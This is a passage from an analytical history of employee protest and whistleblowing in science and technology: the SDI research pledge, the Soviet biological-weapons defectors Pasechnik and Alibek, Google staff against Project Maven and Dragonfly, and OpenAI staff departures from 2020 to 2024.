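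By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed the pledge. According to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, 3,700 faculty and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986, with majorities in 59 physics departments. In October the organisers counted nearly 7,000 signatures, including those of nearly 60% of the combined faculty of 20 leading physics departments.

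Even so, SDI had little trouble finding researchers. An official told The Christian Science Monitor that the latest call for proposals had met an "overwhelming response" (*'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*, 1985). Physics Today reported that the head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of faculty members were interested in contracts. The most likely applicants worked in a few fields such as particle beams, so many signers in other fields were presumably refusing money they would never have sought. Very little SDI research was basic research in any case. Those who refused were easy to replace, and the pledge probably deprived the programme of hardly any labour it needed.

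For some scientists at government and industrial laboratories, signing might have meant promising to resign. Scientists at these laboratories instead wrote to Congress, asking it to limit SDI to exploratory research. More than 1,600 had signed the letter by June 1986, many of them working on SDI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun*.

Their letter matched most physicists' views more closely than the pledge did. In a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, commissioned by a group opposed to SDI, respondents opposed deploying a system by 62% to 23% but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Jack Ruina, who was deeply concerned about SDI's goals, argued in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (Ruina) against pressing colleagues to refuse the money. The pledge worked better as publicity. Supporters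 of SDI set up a rival group, but it had only about 100 scientists by October 1986, so they could not easily present the programme as the consensus of American science.

### Why the programme shrank

The most authoritative technical criticism came from an American Physical Society study group on lasers and particle beams. Its 1987 review, *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis), estimated that every existing candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. The group said that even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn whether such weapons could be effective. It accepted that Livermore had demonstrated an X-ray laser but said nobody had shown that a militarily useful one was possible. Lowell Wood and other supporters disputed the figures and, according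 to the Heritage Foundation's *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI*, put the shortfall for chemical lasers at only about tenfold.

This review cannot have caused SDI's first retreat from beam weapons. While the study was still under way, the programme shifted its emphasis to interceptors that destroy missiles by hitting them, as Physics Today noted when the report came out. Parnas and Woodruff also had little influence on the review. The society had commissioned it because scientists had disagreed since Reagan's speech, and it mentions the software problem without examining it in detail.

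Funding limits and political changes then affected SDI more than any of its critics did. Congress repeatedly gave the programme less than the administration requested. In 1991, with the Cold War ending, President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping a limited attack, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. The Clinton administration renamed the SDI office in 1993 and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles. Scientific doubts had probably made it easier for Congress to hold back money in the 1980s, and the resignations and the pledge contributed to those doubts. But they were part of a much larger body of criticism, and if the Soviet threat had survived, the programme would have had a strong reason to continue.

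Parnas said in 1985 that nobody was going to build the system, and nobody did. That does not prove him right about the software, because the government abandoned the full shield before anyone tried to write the program he thought nobody could trust. Woodruff's judgement was easier to check. Teller had written that Super-Excalibur might be possible in principle within a few years, with moderate support and considerable luck, but nobody produced it in that time.

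## Pasechnik and Alibek: defecting from Soviet biological weapons

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a research institute in Leningrad, went to the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. He told British intelligence that the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons on a vast scale, in breach of a treaty it had signed. Britain and the United States used his information to press the Soviet Union to end the programme. Fuchs and Hall had also given weapons secrets to a rival power, but they did so to help it build the weapon.

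Pasechnik's claims were easier to check than claims about whether a missile shield would work, because they concerned particular buildings. British and American inspectors visited four of them fifteen months after he defected. Ken Alibek, a more senior official, left for the United States in 1992 and described much of the rest of the Soviet programme. The two men exposed its civilian branch and helped to shut parts of it, but inspectors never entered the programme's military laboratories.

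### A treaty without inspectors

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, make or keep germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. Countries must destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful use. They may still study dangerous diseases to make vaccines, and the treaty has no inspectors to check what a laboratory's work is for. The United States, which had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, became one of the treaty's three official custodians, along with Britain and the Soviet Union.

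In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian medical organisation, to research, develop and produce biological weapons. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* puts its staff at several thousand scientists and technicians, while NDU Press (2023) says it employed tens of thousands of scientists and engineers at its peak, so the figures probably measure different things. The defence ministry had its own laboratories, and even senior managers at Biopreparat knew little about decisions at the top.

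Western governments had suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme for a decade before Pasechnik arrived. In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had collected a good deal of intelligence pointing to an illegal programme. In 1984 the US government publicly accused Moscow of running one, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. The accusation led to no admission or inspections. It came alongside a charge, disputed by independent scientists, that the Soviet Union had helped to use toxins in war.

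### The protest of May 1990

Pasechnik gave the two governments a first-hand account. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later took part in all the inspections, described the affair in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to check compliance with treaties. He wrote that only the defection made the intelligence credible enough to get senior policymakers' attention. British officials confirmed Pasechnik's identity, questioned him over several years and shared what he said with Washington. They could compare his account with satellite pictures and earlier reports.

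They were in no hurry to confront Moscow. President George H. W. Bush did not mention the programme when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta in early December 1989, a few weeks after the Berlin Wall fell.

Pasechnik's defection frightened Soviet officials, who realised how much he could reveal, but they still chose to lie. Internal papers published by Hoffman (2010) in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* show that in December they decided to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes. In January the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the matter was under investigation, and exchanging some information about biological weapons. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said before, and the foreign ministry gave way the next day.

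On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors quietly delivered a joint protest in Moscow, saying they had information about a large secret programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the military industries, sent Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme's history. Historians do not know how much Gorbachev had known until then. On 17 May James Baker, the US secretary of state, raised the subject with his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, in a car with only their interpreters present, and gave him a short paper on what the Americans knew. Bush spoke to Gorbachev privately at Camp David in June. In his official reply to Baker in August, Shevardnadze still said, "We have no biological weapons."

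Few whistleblowers' effects are so clearly documented. The papers show that a protest based largely on Pasechnik's information reached Gorbachev within a day, that it was raised repeatedly with him and his foreign minister all summer, and that its first result was a more careful cover-up.

### Four institutes in January 1991

Gorbachev agreed to let British and American experts visit Biopreparat. The two sides then spent months negotiating the length of the visits and the team's size and vaccinations, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

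The visitors chose four institutes that Pasechnik knew well, including his own in Leningrad, so the visits also tested his account. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials kept the team out of some of the most important laboratories by claiming the rooms were under quarantine. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts passed off weapons-testing equipment as agricultural.

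Kelly concluded that the inspections, including the later ones, had confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites they covered but had not produced a "smoking gun". He was partly judging his own work, though, and Alibek provided better corroboration. Alibek had been on the Soviet side during these visits and later told the Americans that their hosts had deceived them.

The Soviet government demanded visits in return, and in December 1991 its experts toured four American sites. They found abandoned bunkers and derelict production lines from before 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a programme in reserve.

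### Yeltsin's decree

The Soviet Union broke up that month. On 11 April 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the Soviet programme had existed and issued a decree banning work that violated the treaty. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the anthrax outbreak, so he had his own reasons to doubt the official story.

Kelly thought the Western investigation had encouraged Yeltsin's admission. The formal inspection agreement cannot have done so, because the three countries signed it five months later, but the protests and the first visits could have. Pasechnik's information and Soviet politics mattered to different degrees at each step:

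| Step | What Pasechnik's information contributed | What political change contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Protest, May 1990 | Most of the new evidence, and the confidence to present it to Gorbachev | Gorbachev wanted good relations with the West |
| Visits, January 1991 | The choice of institutes, and a standard for judging the hosts' explanations | Gorbachev was willing to invite foreigners into secret sites |
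| Admission and decree, April 1992 | Denial had become less believable | Yeltsin led a new state and could blame the old one |
| Closures and conversions in the 1990s | Inspectors knew where to look for changes | Russia could no longer afford many of the institutes |

Kelly wrote that the investigation "could not conceivably have taken place at all in earlier times". But an open-minded Soviet leader was not enough by himself, since the programme had continued for more than four years under Gorbachev before Pasechnik defected. Without the defection, Yeltsin might still have admitted something in 1992, but he would have faced much less pressure to do so, and Western governments would have known far less about what to ask.

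Some of the programme's decline had nothing to do with Pasechnik. The break-up of the Soviet Union left a huge anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in newly independent Kazakhstan, whose government later let the Americans help dismantle it. Kelly thought staff at Obolensk had turned to legitimate work because the money ran out, not because of arms control.

### What Alibek added

Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, was an army colonel and a deputy director of Biopreparat. He had an overview of the whole organisation, whereas Pasechnik had run one institute. In his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, Alibek writes that he left Biopreparat in 1992 after seventeen years and gave American officials "their first comprehensive picture" of its activities.

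Alibek might not have defected without Pasechnik. He was on the team that toured the American sites in December 1991, and he later said that what he saw convinced him the United States had no offensive programme, though his superiors had always justified their work by claiming that it did. The tour took place only because Moscow had insisted on it in return for opening its own sites after Pasechnik's defection.

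Alibek's evidence also made Pasechnik's more believable, much as Hall's reports had done for Fuchs's in Moscow. Saxon (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*, treats Alibek's arrival as confirmation of Pasechnik's story. Neither man could have known everything the other said in secret questioning, though Alibek had seen how his government responded to Pasechnik's defection.

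Specialists were more sceptical of some of Alibek's later public claims, particularly that Soviet scientists had combined smallpox with another deadly virus. Nobody outside Russia could check this, because the work would have been done years earlier in a closed laboratory. Alibek had also gone to work in American biodefence, which gave him a financial interest in the threat. These doubts hardly affect his account of how Biopreparat was organised, because it matched what Pasechnik said and what inspectors saw.

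### How the inspections broke down

In August 1992 Britain and the United States protested again, after information from a defector suggested that illegal work was continuing and that Pasechnik's old institute was involved. On 14 September the three countries issued a joint statement, known as the Trilateral Agreement, in which Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Yeltsin also ordered an inquiry into the institute. When it met that November, the British and American observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The inquiry found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, but the observers disagreed.

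In October 1993 and January 1994, teams visited three new Russian sites and returned to Obolensk. At all three new sites they found signs of illegal work since 1975, including large production plants in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. But Russia defined each site by its legal boundaries, so when two organisations shared a location, inspectors could see the second only by giving up a visit elsewhere.

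Russian inspectors then visited three American sites. Two belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its trade secrets that it admitted the inspectors only after Vice President Al Gore personally intervened. According to VERTIC, the industry's anger contributed to the American decision in July 2001 to reject a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty, which had none.

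The main obstacle was the Russian military. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their own past weapons programmes in April 1994. Russia's account, given in October, fell far short of what they had expected. Russia would not open its military biological sites. The three countries argued about access and made no progress at a last meeting in October 1995. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the US secretary of state about the process, and nobody replied.

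The process still achieved more than any earlier effort. It led Russia to dismantle some equipment at Obolensk. Two other sites changed to different work, though Kelly was unsure how much the inspections contributed to that. Some of the inspectors applied what they had learned to the effort to disarm Iraq. But Biopreparat had always been at the edge of the programme, and in 2002 many of the directors who had done illegal work there were still in their jobs.

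### What the United States says about Russia now

Vladimir Putin denied in 1999 that the illegal Soviet programme had existed. In its April 2025 annual report on arms control, the U.S. State Department (2025) said that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the treaty. It said Russia had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme, and could now produce and use biological weapons for a range of military purposes. The U.S. and Russian governments held no talks on the subject in 2024.

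The Biden administration had prepared that report, according to The Washington Times (2025). In 2025, under President Trump, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency similarly judged that Russia was "probably expanding" its chemical and biological programmes, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Defense Intelligence Agency assesses Russia's counterspace developments and weapons of mass destruction*.

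Most of the evidence for these judgements is secret. The public evidence is mainly satellite pictures of Sergiev Posad, a military site near Moscow where Soviet scientists worked on viral weapons. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites a Washington Post report of ten new buildings under construction there, some of which looked like laboratories for very dangerous germs. A vaccine laboratory might look the same from above. Pasechnik's information was valuable because it showed what was happening inside such buildings, and no comparable witness has spoken publicly about the present programme.

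### Private pressure and public ignorance

Pasechnik told two governments that could put pressure on Gorbachev, because they had standing to complain as custodians of the treaty and he needed their cooperation over Germany and arms control. They complained in private, so he could let inspectors in without first admitting to anything. If Pasechnik had gone to a newspaper, Soviet officials would probably have denied his story in public, as they were already doing over Sverdlovsk, and Gorbachev would have found it harder to change course. When Mirzayanov went to the newspapers two years later, he was imprisoned and no inspections followed.

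The public accusation of 1984 achieved nothing, which gives this argument some support. But the Americans had no inside witness then, and Gorbachev was not yet in power. Nobody made a public accusation backed by Pasechnik's evidence, so we can't know whether one would have failed.

The secrecy kept voters in Britain and the United States from knowing what their governments had learned or how hard they were pressing Moscow. The Spectator (1993) claimed to be the first British publication to name Pasechnik, more than three years after he defected. In the Trilateral Agreement, the three governments had promised regular reports on biological research to legislatures and the public, but they never arranged them. The reports of the visits were still classified in 2002. By then Western officials disagreed about whether the Russian programme was active, dormant or beyond revival, and outsiders had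 no way to judge who was right.

This mattered most when Russia began to stall. The two governments had other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed. Few people knew what the inspectors had found, so few could object when the effort lapsed. Publishing the findings in 1994 would have been less risky than going public in 1989, because Yeltsin had already admitted to the Soviet programme and inspectors had confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. It might have kept up the pressure on Russia, though it could also have strengthened the Russian officers who opposed the visits.

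Russia has since made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme, according to the U.S. State Department. Anyone there who wanted to reveal what they knew would probably have to leave the country first, as Pasechnik did.

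## Google staff against Project Maven and Dragonfly

In 2018 Google employees protested against two projects that the company had kept from most of them. Project Maven used artificial intelligence to find people and vehicles in military drone footage, and Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China. The employees objected to work their own employer had already begun, unlike many of the physicists who refused missile defence money in the 1980s. By mid-2019 Google had given up both projects and promised not to build AI for weapons. Dragonfly never launched, but Maven continued without Google and became the US military's main AI system. Google withdrew its promise in February 2025.

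### The Maven contract and the staff letter

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 to help analysts get through the video from its 1,100 drones. Google won part of the work that September. According to The Intercept (2018), an investigative news site, Google tried to hide its role behind ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. Google executives later played down the contract as worth only $9 million, although the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

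In March 2018, The Intercept and the technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in Project Maven. Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They demanded that Google cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (Software Ethics Casebook). Nearly 4,000 employees had signed the letter by May, when Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen had resigned. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it ended in March 2019.

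The resignations barely reduced Google's workforce of about 88,000. The letter was more worrying for managers, because about one employee in 22 had signed it and some of them might also leave. Giving in was also cheap, since even a loss of $250 million a year would have been less than a quarter of 1% of Google's revenue at the time. No published record shows how executives weighed the letter against the resignations and the bad publicity. But the press reports came first, and without them few employees would have known there was anything to protest.

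On 7 June Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies mainly intended to injure people or directly help to do so, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. This was less than the staff had asked for. Software that labels vehicles in drone video is not itself a weapon, so Google could arguably have taken on a project like Maven without breaking its pledge. A later copy of Google's *AI Principles* also said that the list of exclusions "may evolve".

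That autumn Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, citing possible conflicts with the new principles. Tech Inquiry, which studies government technology contracts, points out that Google also lacked some required certifications and would almost certainly have lost to Amazon or Microsoft. The protest was therefore only part of the reason for the withdrawal.

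### Maven after Google

The Pentagon kept the software Google had already written. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, recounts that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which a Google executive wrote that the new contractor would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers.

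Other large companies were also willing to help. Microsoft was the largest subcontractor on ECS Federal's Maven awards, according to The American Prospect. Jack Poulson, a scientist who left Google over Dragonfly and founded Tech Inquiry, found in federal records that Amazon and Microsoft had won Pentagon contracts worth $50 million for similar work, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*.

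Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, gained the most. It had begun working with the Maven team in 2018 on a way to display the AI's detections alongside other information, so it did not simply take over Google's work. Its product became the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and suggests targets for people to approve. One officer described accepting its suggestions in quick succession.

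Maven's breakthrough came in 2022, when an American army corps began using it to send Ukrainian forces the locations of possible targets. On its busiest day, the corps sent 267. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) described a five-year contract to give thousands of users at five military commands access to the system. The contract was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make the system a permanent programme with its own budget line, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

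By September 2026, Maven had more than 100,000 users, double the number in January. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, also quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. He was promoting the system, and we can't tell from the figure how many of those strikes would have happened without it. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October.

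The protest may have slowed Maven for a while. Kraus calls it a major setback. A member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021, saying better AI would have prevented the mistake. Maven played no part in that strike, and nobody can show that a version built with Google's help would have stopped it. Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, and software that recognises a person still can't determine whether that person is an enemy. Google's algorithms stayed in use until 2020, so any delay before then was probably short. The delay may have grown later, since Google would presumably have kept improving the software if it had stayed. By the Iran war, though, Maven was operating on a scale that nobody had expected in 2018.

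### Dragonfly

Google ran a censored search service in China from 2006 to 2010 and closed it because of state censorship and hacking. In early 2017 it began building another, an app that would block thousands of terms such as "human rights" and link searches to users' phone numbers. Only a few hundred employees knew about it.

The first resistance to Dragonfly came from inside the project. Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer, had the job of reviewing the app's effect on privacy. According to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), his team's report warned that China would expect Google to take part in its system of policing and surveillance. He had planned to present the report to Google's leaders at a meeting in June 2017, but nobody told him the meeting was taking place. He left for another job that year, and said he would probably have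 resigned in protest otherwise. His objections changed nothing at the time, and in July 2018 managers were preparing to launch between January and April 2019. They told staff that the main obstacle was the US trade war with China, which had slowed talks with the officials whose approval Google needed.

The Intercept revealed Dragonfly on 1 August 2018 in *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal* (2018). A week later, The Intercept (2018) reported that engineers had compiled a blacklist of thousands of websites using searches that people in China typed into 265.com, a website Google owned. Google's rules required the privacy team to review any such use of people's searches, but the team learned of it only from the press.

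Its members confronted the managers responsible, and the engineers lost access to the data. That December, The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reported that progress had stopped and that Google had moved several groups of engineers to projects for other countries. The following July, Google vice president Karan Bhatia told a Senate hearing that the company had terminated the project.

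Poulson, then a research scientist at Google, decided to resign in mid-August 2018 and left on August 31. He believed he was one of about five people to quit over Dragonfly (Boing Boing, *Machine learning scientist quits Google over plan to launch censored Chinese search*, 2018). He told The Intercept (2018) that he didn't wait for Google's final decision because by then he would have no chance of changing it. In September he told US senators that some employees might have "actively subverted" the privacy review (The Intercept, 2018).

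AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, says that his resignation and public disclosure contributed to Dragonfly's end. They may have, but there is much better evidence that the original leak did. It came before he resigned, and the privacy team learned about the data from it. The Intercept's account of how work stopped does not mention him. His letter probably helped keep politicians interested, but a group of senators had already called the project "deeply troubling" in August, before he spoke publicly. Vice President Mike Pence demanded its end in October, and Pichai told Congress in December that there were no plans to launch "right now".

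Political pressure gave Google more to lose by launching, but the privacy team's complaint had the most direct effect on the engineers' work. Google's own rules gave the team the authority to object, yet privacy staff had got nowhere the year before, when managers could keep them out of meetings without anyone noticing. Publicity seems to be why the later complaint had an effect. Google's head of operations in China feared that the leak had ruined the chance of launching soon. Because he had championed the project, his fear is good evidence that the leak mattered.

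Even so, Beijing might never have approved the app. The leak clearly helped stop the work, but it less certainly prevented a launch. Amnesty International (2018) worried that Google had shelved the project over internal procedure rather than human rights. That could have made the project easier to revive, although no revival is publicly known.

The protest had a more lasting effect on Dragonfly than on Maven, largely because the Pentagon could hire another contractor for Maven, whereas Dragonfly was Google's own product and ended when Google stopped building it. Baidu, the most popular search engine in China, already offered censored results. Ending Dragonfly kept Google from taking part in the censorship but did not give Chinese users a freer search engine.

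### The end of the weapons pledge

In 2019 the Maven protest looked like a more complete victory than the Dragonfly one, because Google had adopted a written policy on weapons but made no comparable promise about censorship. The weapons policy still allowed general-purpose work for the armed forces, and Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported in *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle* that Google had won a share of a $9 billion contract.

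On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list of things it would not build. James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in a Google post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that countries were competing to lead in it. They believed that democracies should lead, so companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to support national security, among other aims. Google would now assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

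These are reasons for working with democratic governments, which the old principles already allowed. The post does not mention weapons or explain why refusing to build them would put democracies at a disadvantage. Hassabis later told an interviewer that the principles had not changed, because they had always been about weighing benefits against harms. The 2018 version did include that test, but it also ruled out weapons whatever the benefits.

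In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The contract says the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts found no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon to respect those limits. Google must also adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

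Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked. The total later reached about 1,000, a quarter of the number who had signed in 2018. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers' bargaining power. She also said that Google had closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protest, which made it harder for staff to organise. Many employees had not heard about the deal.

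Refusing would also have hurt Google more than it had in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered military contractors to stop using its products.

### Alex Turner's campaign and departure

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to prevent the deal and left after Google signed it. In an account published in 2026, Turner recalls concluding early on that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit but might listen to a few people who would be very hard to replace. The most important of these was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who in 2018 had signed a public pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition Turner wrote asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed certain "red lines".

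Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. These would have required human control over each use of force, with a neutral auditor to check compliance, and banned using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. A board of seven senior staff would have advised on military contracts, and a yearly report to the company's AI staff would have disclosed any cases where executives overruled it. Turner discussed the issue with Dean over lunch in March and sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, who, according to Turner, never gave an assessment. Google signed later that month.

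Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to resign. That is possible, but Dean may have pressed Pichai in private and failed, and outsiders cannot check Turner's account of private conversations. Dean did publicly sign a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon after Turner asked him to. Turner also acknowledges that Google withdrew that February from a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology, after an internal ethics review. Google could evidently still turn down a particular weapons project without the pledge, but under the April contract it may not know what the Pentagon is using its models for.

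Turner knew of only one other person who left over the deal, so these departures probably did not slow Google's work. The campaign may have had more influence on the Pentagon. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018, and that the court brief had added to their concerns. The 2018 protest was therefore still affecting Google's dealings with the Pentagon, but the two signed their contract less than six weeks after the report.

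## OpenAI departures, 2020 to 2025

Google could lose a dozen protesters without much trouble, but OpenAI had only about 770 employees in late 2023, and many were very hard to replace. Other employees had already left to found a rival, Anthropic. That November, nearly all the remaining staff threatened to leave unless the board brought back the chief executive it had dismissed, which it did within days. The following spring, a former researcher revealed that he had refused to sign an exit contract, and within about two weeks OpenAI dropped the harshest terms. Legislators then began writing protections for AI staff who report dangers, but so far these cover much less than OpenAI's former employees asked for.

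### The group that founded Anthropic

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and added a profit-making arm in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, left in December 2020. Several senior colleagues left with him or soon after, including his sister Daniela, who oversaw safety and policy, and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of the GPT-3 language model. They did not criticise OpenAI publicly when they left, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Amodei, who in Hirschman's terms had given up on voice, said in a 2024 interview that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

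The split arguably helped safety by giving Anthropic's founders control of a whole company's research. They put money into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and into training models to follow written principles. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to how dangerous its models' abilities were. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably encouraged them, but the British government was also pressing companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Anthropic also made it easier for unhappy OpenAI researchers to resign by giving them a place to continue the same work.

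Anthropic's plan may also have intensified the race. The company wanted to study the most capable models, so it had to build them and find investors and customers to pay for them. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and chose not to release it. But The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried out ChatGPT a year earlier partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic sped up the competition even though it was holding back its own product. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and told investors that spring that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for others to catch up.

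Anthropic's founding may have both improved safety and increased competition, but the evidence for the effect on competition is better because rival products and their release dates are public, while accidents prevented by safety research can't be counted. Google and Microsoft would have competed even without Anthropic, but the race would have had one fewer leading company. The founders had far more effect by building Anthropic than by leaving OpenAI, which managed well enough without them to release ChatGPT within two years.

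### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November 2023 four of its six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had recently co-written a paper that compared the release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's restraint. The board asked Dario Amodei to take over and discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined.

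Microsoft, by then OpenAI's largest investor, announced on Sunday night that it would hire Altman to run a new AI laboratory. On Monday OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to join him there unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed by the end of the day, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

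This was very different from one resignation, or even twenty. Under the delay formula from the first section, if 700 of 770 equally productive staff leave and nobody replaces them, the remaining 70 take eleven years to do a year's work. OpenAI could have hired replacements, but the leavers would have started work together at Microsoft, which already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. The board would have kept control of a company with almost no staff while the same people built the same models at Microsoft, where the board had no say.

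Employees who signed the letter also risked little, because Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted one. Altman's dismissal, by contrast, endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the board had given staff no detailed reason for accepting that loss. Business Insider later reported that many employees did not want to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressured to sign, so fewer might have left than had threatened to. But the board could not safely assume that they would stay. The Google staff who opposed Project Maven had much less leverage, since they were a small minority and their letter did not threaten a mass departure.

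The result favoured Altman, Microsoft and employees with shares. It weakened the one body that could overrule OpenAI's management for the sake of safety, but this does not show that the directors were right about Altman. Outsiders knew who had won within five days but waited months to hear much about what had caused the dispute. In March 2024, a law firm hired by the new board concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal and that the dispute was not about the safety of OpenAI's products. Toner said in May that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, and that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

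### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in mid-May 2024. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported a few days later that the team had never received its promised share.

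OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its members to other groups. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the company's alignment research. Less than three months later, in August, he left for Anthropic, which Leike had joined in May. Schulman said he was leaving to concentrate on alignment, not because of a lack of support.

Leike's post drew wide attention. On 28 May OpenAI announced a safety and security committee of its board, and Altman sat on it until September. The company may already have been planning a committee, and it did not restore Leike's team. Leike got what he wanted by moving to Anthropic, where he led similar research. His resignation did OpenAI the harm that Hirschman described, because it removed one of the most senior people arguing for more safety work.

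### The contract Kokotajlo did not sign

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, his first posts said he had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety, but did not mention his exit contract. On 11 May he confirmed in a comment that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and that the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the shares at $1.7 million to $2 million.

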